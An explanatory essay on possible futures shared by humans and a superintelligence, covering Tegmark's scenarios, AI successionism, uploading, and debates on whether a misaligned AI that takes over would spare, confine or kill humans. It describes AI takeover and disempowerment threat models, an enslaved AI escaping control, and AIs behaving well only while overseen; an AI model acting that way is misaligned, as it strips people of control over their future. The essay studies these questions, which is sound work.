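# Human life alongside superintelligence: the possible futures, and how they compare with the agricultural and industrial revolutions

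## Which futures have both humans and a superintelligence in them?

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built one, but writers have imagined human life beside one for decades. The futures they describe have little in common. People might live on the proceeds of land they sold to machines, live in a comfortable enclosure, copy their minds into computers, or live under a benevolent AI ruler. Writers often claim that any of these futures would change human life as much as farming or the Industrial Revolution did. Testing that claim requires sorting the futures first, because several famous ones have no superintelligence and several others have no humans.

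An AI is aligned when its aims match what its makers, or people in general, want from it. Makers and the public can want different things, so an AI that does exactly what a small group of owners wants may be a disaster for everybody else.

As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems do expert work in mathematics and programming. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes circles in San Francisco where people expect AI to start improving itself within months. Alignment has not kept up with these capabilities. The Chinese commentary *迎接被深度“去权”的未来* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at full speed for long.

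A superintelligence could leave humanity extinct, alive but without control of its own affairs, or alive and in control. The second outcome, disempowerment, is the hardest to define. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence over civilization's direction and of every realistic means of regaining it, though people may still be alive and prosperous. A society that lets machines run its power grid and courts has only delegated those jobs if it can still replace the machines or revise the arrangement. Once it can do neither, it has lost control, even if no dramatic event marked the change.

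### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) describes twelve scenarios that could follow the race to build human-level AI. Humans live alongside a superintelligence in six of them. Tegmark defines superintelligence as general intelligence far beyond human level, and intelligence as only the ability to accomplish complex goals, so a superintelligence need not be kind or conscious.

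An AI is clearly in charge in three of those six. The *benevolent dictator* runs the world by strict rules, guided by a subtle model of human flourishing. It ends poverty and disease and divides Earth into sectors for different tastes (a knowledge sector, a party sector, many religious ones). It also makes everyone wear a bracelet that can monitor, sedate or kill the wearer. People know all this, and most approve. The *protector god* also wants people to be happy, but it hides. It intervenes in ways small enough to pass for luck, so that people still feel in control of their lives, and it allows some preventable suffering to avoid being discovered. The *zookeeper* keeps some humans much as zoos keep pandas, and the humans sometimes lament their fate.

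In the other three futures, people keep some control, independence or property. In *enslaved god*, humans confine a superintelligence and use what it invents, for good or ill depending on who they are. Tegmark thinks some AI researchers aim for this by default. The *gatekeeper* is a superintelligence whose only purpose is to stop anyone from building another. It otherwise leaves people alone, even if they torment each other or are heading for extinction. In *libertarian utopia*, many competing superintelligences own enormous machine zones, while people live in mixed zones or in zones reserved for unenhanced humans. The only law protects everyone's private property.

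Three more scenarios have surviving humans and no superintelligence. In *egalitarian utopia*, which Tegmark takes from Marshall Brain's 2003 novel *Manna*, people have a guaranteed income and robots build whatever they ask for, free of charge, but humans still do the inventing. In *1984*, a worldwide surveillance state bans dangerous AI research. In *reversion*, people farm and fish with early medieval tools. The remaining scenarios are *conquerors*, in which AIs kill everyone; *descendants*, in which AIs gently replace humanity; and *self-destruction*, in which people cause their own extinction without a superintelligence.

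The book's own summary of the chapter lists only five scenarios of peaceful coexistence and puts the gatekeeper under ways of preventing superintelligence. But the gatekeeper belongs among the six because it is itself a superintelligence that prevents a second one, and the people in that world live beside it whether or not they ever notice.

Reversion belongs with the futures that have no superintelligence, but only because the one that helps to bring it about destroys itself. In Tegmark's book, an engineered pandemic cuts the population to about 100 million and kills everybody who knows any science. Robots controlled by the superintelligence, called Prometheus, then raze the cities and remove every trace of modern technology. Prometheus and the last of the robots are destroyed in a thermonuclear explosion. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), which gives each scenario one line on the website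 of Tegmark's institute, makes reversion sound like a return to Amish ways.

A world that starts as one of these futures might not stay that way. Tegmark points out that *Manna* never explains why its society has no superintelligence yet, and that the brain-linked network its people use might become one. The enslaved god may escape human control. In the libertarian utopia, the rival AIs may merge or the smartest may take over, and it isn't obvious why any of them would keep respecting the property of humans they don't need. Why a superintelligence would spare people at all is a large, separate question.

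### Who decides, what people are made of, what they live on

The six scenarios differ in many details, but most of what matters to the people living in them depends on who makes the decisions, what people's bodies and minds are made of, and where their livelihood comes from.

| Scenario | Who decides | What people are made of | What they live on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Property owners, chiefly the AIs | Flesh, flesh and machine, or software | Their own property; many sell land to the AIs for a permanent income |
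| Benevolent dictator | One AI, openly | Flesh, some with implants | Whatever the AI provides |
| Gatekeeper | Humans, on everything except building a rival superintelligence | Flesh, or flesh and machine | Free goods and a guaranteed income, if it guards an egalitarian utopia |
| Protector god | One AI, in secret, though it mostly lets people choose | Presumably flesh | A human economy, with discreet hints |
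| Enslaved god | Whoever holds the AI | Presumably flesh | Wealth from the AI, shared as its holders see fit |
| Zookeeper | One AI | Flesh | The AI's upkeep |

Tegmark opens the chapter with seven questions for the reader, including two of these three. The third, income, is missing, although it is what separates his two utopias, one based on property rights and the other on abolishing property.

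The column on who decides also shows that most of these futures fit "survival with control" badly. The dictator and the zookeeper rule people outright. The protector god leaves people with a feeling of control and much everyday choice, but it can overrule them whenever it likes without their ever knowing, which counts as disempowerment by the test of a way back. In libertarian utopia the human-only zones govern themselves, but no human can challenge the AIs that own most of the planet. The gatekeeper comes closest to leaving humanity in charge, though it involves one decision that nobody can ever revisit. The enslaved god keeps only some humans in control. If those are a dozen people in one company or government, everyone else may be as powerless as under the dictator and have a worse ruler.

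Longer lists show the same pattern. Globaia's *How It Could Go* plots 26 forms of coexistence by how much control humans retain and how much wellbeing results, and most of them involve giving up control. Such a chart collects the futures people have imagined, so its proportions shouldn't be read as odds.

In their April 2023 blog post *Five Worlds of AI*, the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak divide the possible futures differently. A summary of the post arranges their five worlds as a tree. If AI progress stalls, the result is AI-Fizzle, which LessWrong's *AI-Fizzle* defines as a world where AI affects civilization less than the industrial revolution or the computer did. If AI keeps advancing and civilization remains recognizable, the result is Futurama or AI-Dystopia. Both have the same technology, with AI still a tool and its effects comparable to those of the industrial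 revolution, but in Futurama it mostly relieves poverty, while in AI-Dystopia it is mostly used to enrich an elite and surveil everyone else. If civilization does not remain recognizable, the AIs either treat people as benevolent gods would (Singularia) or wipe them out through hostility or indifference (Paperclipalypse).

Singularia is the only scenario that puts humans beside a superintelligence, whereas Tegmark has six. In Singularia, the AIs lead and supply people with unlimited abundance, so it closely resembles Tegmark's benevolent dictator scenario. His enslaved god scenario has no counterpart, because the AI that people keep as a tool in Futurama is not a superintelligence. None of Tegmark's twelve scenarios has AI progress stalling. In those without a superintelligence, people have banned the research, forgotten the technology, seen no reason to build one or died out first.

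The five worlds don't specify what people are made of. In the comments on the post, the physicist John Preskill asked where to find the world in which everyone becomes a cyborg. Aaronson replied that it was probably a part of Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one sees cyborg life as heaven, hell or neither. Another commenter said the list had nothing like *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson's book about a world full of uploaded minds, where the change is huge and people disagree about whether it is good. Both complaints arise because the names of the worlds already imply a verdict, and Aaronson and Barak themselves allow that the same future might be Futurama to some people and AI-Dystopia to others. If we ask instead who decides, what people are made of and what they live on, two people can at least agree on a description of a future before they argue about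 whether they would like it.

Yee's *Immortality & A Galactic Future* cites a broader scheme from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which divides futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. The scheme sorts futures by how far a civilization gets, so it is little use here, since a zoo and a libertarian utopia could both fall under posthumanity.

### Who counts as a surviving human?

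The sorting so far assumes that a surviving human is easy to recognize. Uploading undermines that assumption by copying the working structure of a brain into a computer, which then runs as that mind. Many people in Tegmark's libertarian utopia have uploaded themselves.

Uploads don't count as human on a strict biological test. Sienicki and Sienicki define extinction as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*, and a planet inhabited only by uploads would meet that definition, however contented they were. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) makes this argument against much of Silicon Valley. Torres distinguishes people who want AI successors from people who want to become "posthumans" themselves, by merging with machines or by uploading. The second group often rejects the first group's goal, but Torres thinks both are planning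 the end of our species.

Tegmark places uploads at the far end of a line that starts with eyeglasses and pacemakers and runs through ever more artificial bodies until only the software is left. It is hard to say at which step a person on that line stops being human, but that doesn't show that an upload is human, since two things can differ without a sharp border between them.

A future with both biological humans and uploads has human survivors on any view. Whether a future with only uploads has them depends on whether one cares about the species or about individual people. Uploads do not continue the species, and an upload continues a person's life only if a copy is the same person as the original, which philosophers dispute.

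AI descendants are an easier case. In Tegmark's scenario, every human gets an adorable robot child that learns from its parents and adopts their values, while a worldwide one-child policy phases people out. The last generation dies believing it was the luckiest ever. Nobody who was alive carries on in any form, and Tegmark calls this a human-extinction scenario. He says that over the billions of years that follow, it differs from conquest by AI only in how the last humans were treated and what they believed would come next.

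### Would it be right to let AI take over from us?

Some people, called AI successionists, think this would be no loss, or even that humans have a duty to bring it about. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium about building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the attendees that AI could be just a tool for human flourishing. The organizer, Dan Faggella, replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

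The view also has wealthy supporters. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), retells a 2015 quarrel in which Google's cofounder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. Musk seems to have since moved toward Page's view. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* traces his remarks about humanity as a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing left to do). In 2014 he hoped that this was not all we were. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) records that by October 2026 he was calling the spread of superintelligence to the stars a great success for such a bootloader. Many people read that as an endorsement of replacing humanity.

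The case rests mainly on impartiality. If what matters is that someone somewhere leads an interesting and joyful life, it is hard to see why they must have human DNA. One commenter on Aaronson and Barak's post made this argument and would call any future with such lives Singularia, whether or not the lives are human. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) describes, and then rejects, the further argument that once AI is better than people at nearly everything, standing in its way looks like parochial selfishness, especially given the mess people have made of the world so far. Another argument is that machines are the means of carrying Earth's life beyond Earth. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, finds four speakers who hold this view.

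Alexander can picture AI heirs he would accept, with hopes, factions, monuments and art that humans could no more follow than a caveman could follow *Ulysses*, but he isn't sure we would get them. Consciousness may belong to only a few kinds of information processing, so the successors could be clever and feel nothing. They might form one hive mind with no individuals in it. Music may be an accident of the human brain that unrestrained optimization would remove. Tegmark also worries that a superintelligence with almost any goal could fake the qualities people hope for, and that once the last human is dead, nobody would remain to hold it to its promises.

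Another problem is that if one simply adds up wellbeing, a big enough population of lives barely worth living beats any smaller population of excellent ones. Derek Parfit called this the "Repugnant Conclusion". By the same reasoning, trillions of faintly happy AIs would outweigh humanity. *Eigenism* (2026) blocks this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that credits each member of a group with what the group gains, on average, when that member joins. Interchangeable minds all contribute the same thing, so they split one credit among them, and extra copies add almost nothing. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* had proposed replacing every human with a copy of the AI model Claude 3 Opus, as a form of successionism that doesn't maximize anything to infinity. Under the Shapley rule, all those copies together would count for little more than one. However, the rule also seems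 to give less weight to an ordinary person whose qualities many others share.

Alexander imagines an alien fleet, more advanced than us and fully conscious, on its way to kill everyone and take the planet. He bets that even Page would fight it. Resisting would be no more bigoted than it was for Native Americans to resist being wiped out by colonists, because people don't lose their rights to life, liberty and property when someone smarter arrives. This argument rules out accepting conquest, but it doesn't address humans stepping aside voluntarily. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats that as a real danger, since an ideology might persuade humanity to give up setting its own goals without any machine seizing power. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* predicts that such ideologies will spread because the risks of AI are painful to think about and it is a relief to hear that replacement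 is heroic or inevitable. That may well explain their appeal, but it doesn't settle whether the successionists are right.

If AI minds could be conscious, varied and better than us, that would be a reason to let them exist. The argument that humans should disappear needs a further premise, such as that people would take up resources the AIs could put to better use. But a few billion humans on one planet would use a tiny share of the resources of a civilization that has the galaxy. Alexander's own optimistic story leaves open whether humans die out or stay on Earth while the machines go elsewhere.

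## Why would a superintelligence leave humans alive?

In most of Tegmark's futures with both humans and a superintelligence, the superintelligence could kill everyone and doesn't. The simplest explanation is that it is aligned. If its aims include people living well, it keeps them alive however many resources that takes, and whether or not they have anything to offer in return. Its makers wouldn't have to write out every human value. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, allows that an AI could in principle aim at whatever people are trying to do, or would try to do if they were wiser. But Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect a superintelligence to kill everybody, think developers have no realistic hope of building such an AI while they don't understand the inner workings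 of the AIs they train.

An AI that isn't aligned might still have a reason to spare people. It might care about them slightly, as one concern among many. It might do better by trading with them, living under the same laws and keeping its promises than by taking what they have. It might also want to study them. Most of the debate has been about the first reason, because keeping humans alive seems to take so few resources that even slight concern might be enough.

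### What would it cost to spare humans?

A superintelligence that wanted as much energy as possible might build a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around the Sun that catches all of its light. To keep Earth habitable, it would have to leave a gap. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with an area of πR², where R is Earth's radius. By the time sunlight has travelled the distance d to Earth, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth's share of the light is therefore

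πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d²

Earth has a radius of 6.37 million metres and orbits 149.6 billion metres from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light.

An AI that spared humans may lose more from the delay than from the sunlight it left them. Factories spreading across the planet at full speed could boil the oceans, so an AI that wanted people to survive might have to build more slowly or shelter them. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that this would delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually reach. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), puts it between a billionth and a trillionth. For comparison, a trillionth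 of the world's annual income is about $100.

The low-cost argument adds three further premises to this estimate:

- Sparing humans would cost the AI less than a billionth of what it will eventually have.
- The AI gives human survival enough weight to pay that price.
- It doesn't have some stronger wish, such as spite or a plan to remake people, that gets in the way.
- It can afford to wait, because humans don't threaten it and no rival will overtake it in the meantime.

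If all of these hold, humans survive. Few people in the debate dispute the price, so the disagreement is about the other three.

### What if the AI gives humans no weight?

Yudkowsky argues that the size of the solar system isn't enough to keep humans safe. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he takes the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth, applies it to the businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, then $170 billion, and gets $77. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but he won't unless he wants to. Likewise, a superintelligence that doesn't care about Earth would gain nothing by letting that sunlight through, and would have slightly less of everything it does want.

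Commenters replied that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, a far larger share of his wealth than $77, and that he would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species. They are probably right about Arnault, but that helps humanity only if the AI has charitable wishes too. Yudkowsky's point is that an AI won't have such wishes just because fulfilling them would use little of its resources. He adds that an AI that did care about humans wouldn't need a big solar system to keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, though growing their food would take more.

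An AI might not want all of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky answers that companies train AIs to be tenacious, because tenacious AIs solve harder problems. If OpenAI built one that escaped into the woods with a single solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Even if most superintelligences were easygoing, a single ambitious one could use up the sunlight.

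He also rejects the hope that a little concern for humans is easier to produce than a lot. In the *Transcript* of a follow-up session with the podcast Bankless, he compares producing a little concern to writing an operating system that is usually DOS but occasionally Windows 11, which would still require writing all of Windows 11. The comparison holds if concern for humans is complicated and engineers must build it in deliberately. But an AI might pick up some concern from training on human writing, without anyone having solved alignment.

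### What if it cares in the wrong way?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that even an AI with a real but slight interest in people would probably do something other than leave them living freely. An AI that wants "free people getting what they want", and will spend a billionth of the universe on it, might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wishes for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares use these examples to show how many ways an AI could care about people, and don't expect any particular one to happen.

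The AI's other preferences could also distort its concern for humans. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, from the same supplement, compares this to the way people conserve other species. People campaign for pandas but neglect the giant earwig. Given the technology, many would change the screwworm fly so that its larvae stopped eating living flesh. An AI that wanted to preserve humans in a similar way might breed a version of them without loneliness or without music.

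The ways of preserving people that take the fewest resources make this objection stronger. Greenblatt thinks that saving the whole Earth would take more resources than keeping people in a shelter while the oceans boil, and that running them as uploads might take only a trillionth of the AI's resources. An AI willing to use very little on people might upload them whether they agreed or not. Greenblatt counts uploading as death if the person would still object to it after thinking it over.

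### Would a little kindness come by default?

Christiano's main evidence is that humanity spends, or would spend, far more than a trillionth of its resources on protecting nature, helping aliens if it met any, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods whose existence most of the people involved doubt. He thinks preferences form messily, so a mind has many chances to end up caring somewhat about the civilization that made it. He knows of no plausible model of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI would be completely indifferent to humans. The researcher Carl Shulman, commenting in the same discussion, agreed with him almost entirely.

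Soares also partly agrees. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation, which he doesn't count as sparing anyone. The two sides are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest. They disagree mostly about whether an AI would care about actual people and what those people want.

In the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt argues that a superintelligence could spare humans out of some respect for their wishes. He says that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, because humans have some respect for the wishes of whoever already exists. He finds it reasonably likely that AIs would pick up a little of this. Others replied that he is generalizing from a single kind of mind, which is true, but the opposing case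 has no evidence from superhuman minds either. The friendly behaviour of present-day AIs doesn't settle the matter, because a system can have many reasons to behave well while people have power over it, and only some of those reasons would remain once people lost that power.

Another commenter argued that caring slightly about something doesn't imply giving up a small share of one's resources for it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, not one percent of it on apples. If sparing Earth means giving up one galaxy out of billions, that is a tiny fraction of what the AI has, but it is also a hundred billion stars, and the AI may have a use for every one of them. Greenblatt replied that by caring slightly he means being willing to give up a small share of whatever one has, however much that is. Humans often behave this way. Whether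 a superintelligence would is probably the most important open question in the dispute, because an AI that merely adds up the value of what it could build with each star would never set any aside for humans.

### Humans as a threat or an obstacle

Soares describes a reason besides saving energy that a superintelligence might kill people. A civilization that has just built one superintelligence can build another, which might be a serious rival. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to destroy humanity than to watch it forever. Shulman disagrees, at least about a mature AI civilization, which he says could assign several superintelligent police to every human using a small fraction of the resources needed to keep the humans fed.

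A small amount of kindness toward humans does little to protect them while an AI is still fighting to take over. The AI may be weak enough to need threats or a plague to win, or it may be fighting other AIs, so that a two-day delay would lose it the war. Christiano considers such conflict the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover, well ahead of an AI killing people for their atoms. In *1/trillion kindness seems to directly imply a small utopia*, he puts the chance of AI killing most people at about 50% and counts several routes toward it besides indifference, including AIs that care a bit but fail to coordinate.

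Greenblatt estimates how likely humans are to survive if misaligned AIs seize power. He gives an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because they care or because someone else, such as an alien civilization, would give them something in return. He puts the chance that this motive isn't enough at 20%, since the AIs might be impatient or caught in an industrial race. That leaves about a 70% chance that they have a sufficient motive to spare humans. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want people dead, he arrives at a 25% chance of extinction and expects about half of all living people to die.

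Greenblatt later became a little less hopeful. He now gives only a 35% chance that AIs would care enough on their own to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. He gives about a 75% chance that deals with outside parties would be a sufficient incentive, provided the AIs care about such deals. His optimism therefore depends more on these deals than on kindness. None of these figures is a measurement, and he calls the notes low-effort. The figures are useful mainly for showing which assumption affects the answer most.

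### Is survival without power the default?

Vladimir Nesov, in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), argues that the most likely result of present AI development is that humanity survives and lives well but never gets more than a small fraction of the universe. In replies to readers, he gives roughly 20% to extinction, 2% to humanity getting a significant part of the cosmos, and perhaps 1% to futures warped against people's considered wishes. That leaves more than three quarters for comfortable disempowerment.

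Nesov argues that if people came across a civilization of intelligent octopuses and could keep it safe with very little effort, they probably wouldn't let it die. He thinks that training on human writing, plus half-successful efforts at alignment, could leave AIs with about that much goodwill. He then assumes that the AIs eventually become so strong that humans pose no danger to them, so acting on that goodwill would require them to give up almost nothing. Medicine, comfort and good government depend on know-how, which a superintelligence would have in unlimited supply, so it would have no reason to provide them badly. Only matter would stay scarce. He concludes that the one lasting harm to expect is a shortage of matter, which would also leave humans little or no chance to grow as powerful as the AIs.

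His figures for the universe fit Greenblatt's estimate of how much a superintelligence would give up by sparing humans. About four billion galaxies are within reach, and cosmic expansion carries one of them out of range every few years, so a year's delay for the sake of humans would lose roughly one part in ten billion of what it could reach.

Nesov also responds to the comparison with factory farms. Farm animals suffer as a side effect of people cheaply getting what they want from them, but a mature superintelligence has no use for humans and so no such motive. This is a good reason to doubt that it would exploit people for labour or food. It doesn't rule out the edited humans that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, because that harm comes from the AI's tastes.

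Nesov himself says that this outcome depends entirely on the AI's goodwill. It seems less fragile than one reader claimed in arguing that a little less concern would mean extinction and a little more would mean sharing power. Any willingness to spend between a trillionth and, say, a thousandth of the universe on humans would produce Nesov's outcome, and that is a billionfold range. The greater danger is that the AI's concern is exactly zero or, like the peach-buyer's, never leads to any spending.

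The other weak point is the transition. Nesov allows that the years before AIs have an overwhelming advantage could bring catastrophe. He hopes the first AIs to match humans will be afraid of building something smarter that they can't control, and will enforce a pause until they know how to control it. A reader objected that AIs may not feel loyal to their current values and may press ahead.

His scenario may also disappoint people who are alive today, because by "the future of humanity" he means whatever grows out of present civilization, which needn't include any biological humans. He grants that a stingy superintelligence could let everyone die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, which would still count as survival in his sense.

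### Would AIs respect human property?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks law could protect humans even if the machines aren't kind. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares preparing for superior machines to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell and needn't care whether the locals share their values, as long as the locals respect property. If robots keep the peace with humans through the same law that they use among themselves, he argues, they can't easily rob the humans without damaging a law they need. An AI that helped to cancel the weakest owners' property claims would have to worry that its own might be cancelled next.

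*Superintelligence and Law* supports part of this. It predicts that AI agents will use contracts and courts to cooperate and compete with one another as well as with people. But a group can use courts without opening them to everyone. European settlers in the Americas enforced contracts with each other while they took land from the people who lived there. AIs could do the same if they could easily tell humans from AIs, which they probably could. One commenter on Soares's post points out that constant war among the colonial powers didn't protect the peoples they conquered.

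Hanson's argument is strongest when there are many AIs of similar strength and their property is so mixed up with human property that nobody can cancel one without cancelling the other. It fails if a single AI rules, because that AI has no equals to keep the peace with. It also fails if the AIs find something better than courts, such as inspecting each other's code or merging.

Humans could also lose their property lawfully. A reader of Yudkowsky's post asked how a society could respect the property rights of dogs when nobody could check whether a dog had been cheated in a deal. Humans bargaining with superintelligences might be in a similar position. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren (2024) doubts that humans would keep living off their capital in a competitive AI economy, even if they owned all the capital at the start and nobody broke the law.

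Some argue that trade would protect even people who own no property, because of the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs, they work 25 and 45 hours, so both gain even though Freedonia makes both goods faster.

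The calculation assumes that the Sylvanians stay on their land. Freedonia might do better by removing them and using the land. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than the hay they ate. A superintelligence would have to compare what people can make for it with what it could make from the sunlight and soil that support them, and people would be unlikely to produce more.

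Promises might protect humans better than trade would. If an AI made a bargain with humans while it was still weak, it could have a reason to keep its word later, since other powerful minds may be watching or may turn up one day. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argues that an AI that killed its creators would look like a bad partner, and that sparing them would make it look like a good one while using few resources. Another commenter replied that cheating someone who can never retaliate reveals little about how one treats equals.

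Greenblatt has a related hope that outsiders would reward the AI for sparing humans. This could happen through deals with aliens the AI meets in space, or through "acausal trade", in which two parties who can't communicate each do what the other wants because each can predict the other. But these trading partners might not want what people want for themselves. Some might want free humans on a living Earth, while others might want frozen specimens or uploads.

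### Humans as objects of study

A superintelligence might keep humans alive because it finds them interesting. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) imagines how a conscious superintelligence might regard people. The paper suggests that it might value experiences it can't reproduce without a body, such as heartbreak, a good meal or the sight of a sunset, but that human reasoning and science wouldn't impress it.

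Van Belle also lists eight moral principles that a superintelligence might hold and rates each by confidence. One rated high is "recurprocity", the hope that a being which treats its inferiors well will be treated well by its own successors. Another is insurance, or preserving older species in case they have something irreplaceable. But Van Belle gives the same rating to the principle that lesser minds get fewer rights and resources, and has low confidence that more conscious beings are more moral or that an AI would feel it owed its creators anything. Van Belle states that the list has no empirical support, so the ratings are a way to start a discussion. They also apply only to a superintelligence that is conscious and acts on moral beliefs, and neither can be assumed.

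Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would keep humans alive out of curiosity. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* argues that it could do science without feeling anything like fascination. Even if it were fascinated by minds, it could use the same matter to build ones far more interesting than ours. An AI that valued its own history might be satisfied with a record of where everyone's atoms used to be. In the most plausible survival story Yudkowsky and Soares know of, the AI sells such a record to distant aliens, who then run copies of people in a zoo.

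An AI could also keep people in captivity to study them. Nesov points out that farm animals suffer because somebody has a use for them. A superintelligence that studied people would have a use for them too, and a reason to arrange their lives to suit the research.

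## Would humans kept like zoo animals live well?

In Tegmark's zookeeper scenario, the AI meets only the most basic needs in Abraham Maslow's pyramid of human needs. People get food, safety and a habitat stable enough to keep them interesting to watch. The AI maintains a breeding population for roughly the same reasons people keep vintage computers in museums. Tegmark points out that people design zoos more for the visitors than for the pandas, so he expects the humans' lives to be less fulfilling than they could be.

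He also describes a second way humans could end up kept like zoo animals. Programmers might tell a friendly AI to keep at least a billion humans safe and happy. The AI might then confine them to a huge compound with good food, medicine, virtual reality and recreational drugs, and use the rest of the Earth for something else. The residents wouldn't be hungry or ill, but many people would hesitate to say they were living well.

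### Zoos, pets, reserves and wards

Writers on AI use "zoo" loosely, for almost any life that a stronger party allows a weaker one. People already have several such arrangements with animals and with each other, including wardship, in which the law puts a child or an incapacitated adult in a guardian's care.

| Arrangement | Who controls movement | Who controls breeding | Way out | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
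| Zoo | The keeper | The keeper | Rare, through release programmes | Display, research, conservation |
| Pet | The owner | The owner or a breeder | None that ends well for most pets | The owner's company and pleasure |
| Nature reserve | The animals, inside a boundary | The animals | Often possible, at the animal's own risk | Preserving a species or a landscape |
| Ward | The guardian, within the law | The ward, with legal limits on the guardian | Growing up, regaining capacity, or a court order | The ward's own good |

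Only a ward has someone supervising the keeper. Tegmark's first zookeeper scenario matches a zoo in every column of the table. The purpose of his happiness compound is something like a guardian's, but no court supervises it and the people inside have no way out.

Elon Musk has compared future humans both to pets and to animals in a reserve. Snyder (2015) reported that he told the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson a superintelligence would treat people like "pet Labradors", and Mills (2026) reports in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that he still holds this view. Tyson replied that the machines might breed docile humans and get rid of the violent ones, according to Siegel (2015) in *Elon Musk claims artificial intelligence will treat humans like 'labradors'*. People did something similar to turn wolves into Labradors. A Labrador is content in somebody's house partly because,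 over many generations, breeders favoured dogs that liked living with people. A Labrador's contentment is therefore weak evidence about how humans would feel as pets, unless the AI also altered the humans.

Musk's other comparison comes from an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast in October 2026. He said that people could hardly expect to control digital intelligence a million times greater than their own, but that it might have no interest in ruling them. In the Chinese translation published by 虎嗅网, he likens this to the way people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, drawing a boundary and leaving them to live their lives. 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言：未来AI看人类就像看黑猩猩* (2026) puts the chimpanzees in a forest, and another Chinese translation puts them in a jungle. The setting matters because a reserve has staff whose job is to keep out loggers and poachers, while chimpanzees in an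 unprotected forest depend on people's lack of interest in them, which lasts only until someone wants the timber.

Musk has used the same apes as a warning. Axios' *Elon Musk* quotes him saying in an earlier interview that when humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed them into a very small habitat, and that few gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees remain. On a *Tablet* podcast reported in December 2026, he said humans might be a "chimpanzee tribe" beside digital intelligence, but also civilization's most dependable safety net, because superintelligence hasn't yet proved reliable. He declined to reduce humanity to a bootloader. A human reserve would then serve as a backup, rather like a seed bank, though it would be needed less as the machines proved reliable.

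Steve Wozniak, Apple's cofounder, also expects something like a reserve. Snyder quotes his view that the machines will be smart enough to know they must preserve nature, and that humans are part of nature. Rise for Animals' *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* (2026) argues that people should worry more about being farmed, with AI breeding and using humans as people do livestock. But AI would farm humans only if it had some use for their bodies or labour. Nesov doubts it would, so the rest of this section uses zoos for the comparison.

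### How captive animals fare

The best-known evidence against zoos comes from elephants. *Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants* (Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues, 2008) used records of 786 female elephants in European zoos from 1960 to 2005. It compared the African ones with 1,089 elephants in Kenya's Amboseli National Park, and the Asian ones with 2,905 elephants that worked for Burma's state timber company.

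Female African elephants born in zoos lived a median of 16.9 years. In Kenya's Amboseli National Park, the median was 56.0 years, or 35.9 including deaths caused by people. Asian elephants born in captivity lived a median of 18.9 years in zoos and 41.7 years in Burmese timber camps. An Asian zoo elephant's first pregnancy had a 42% chance of producing a calf that survived to age one, half the chance in Burma.

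The Burmese elephants are also captive. They haul logs by day but usually forage in the forest with other elephants at night. The Asian half of the study therefore compares two kinds of captivity, and the elephants that did heavy labour lived more than twenty years longer than those in zoos. In this case, what the animals can do with their time matters more than how much control their keepers have.

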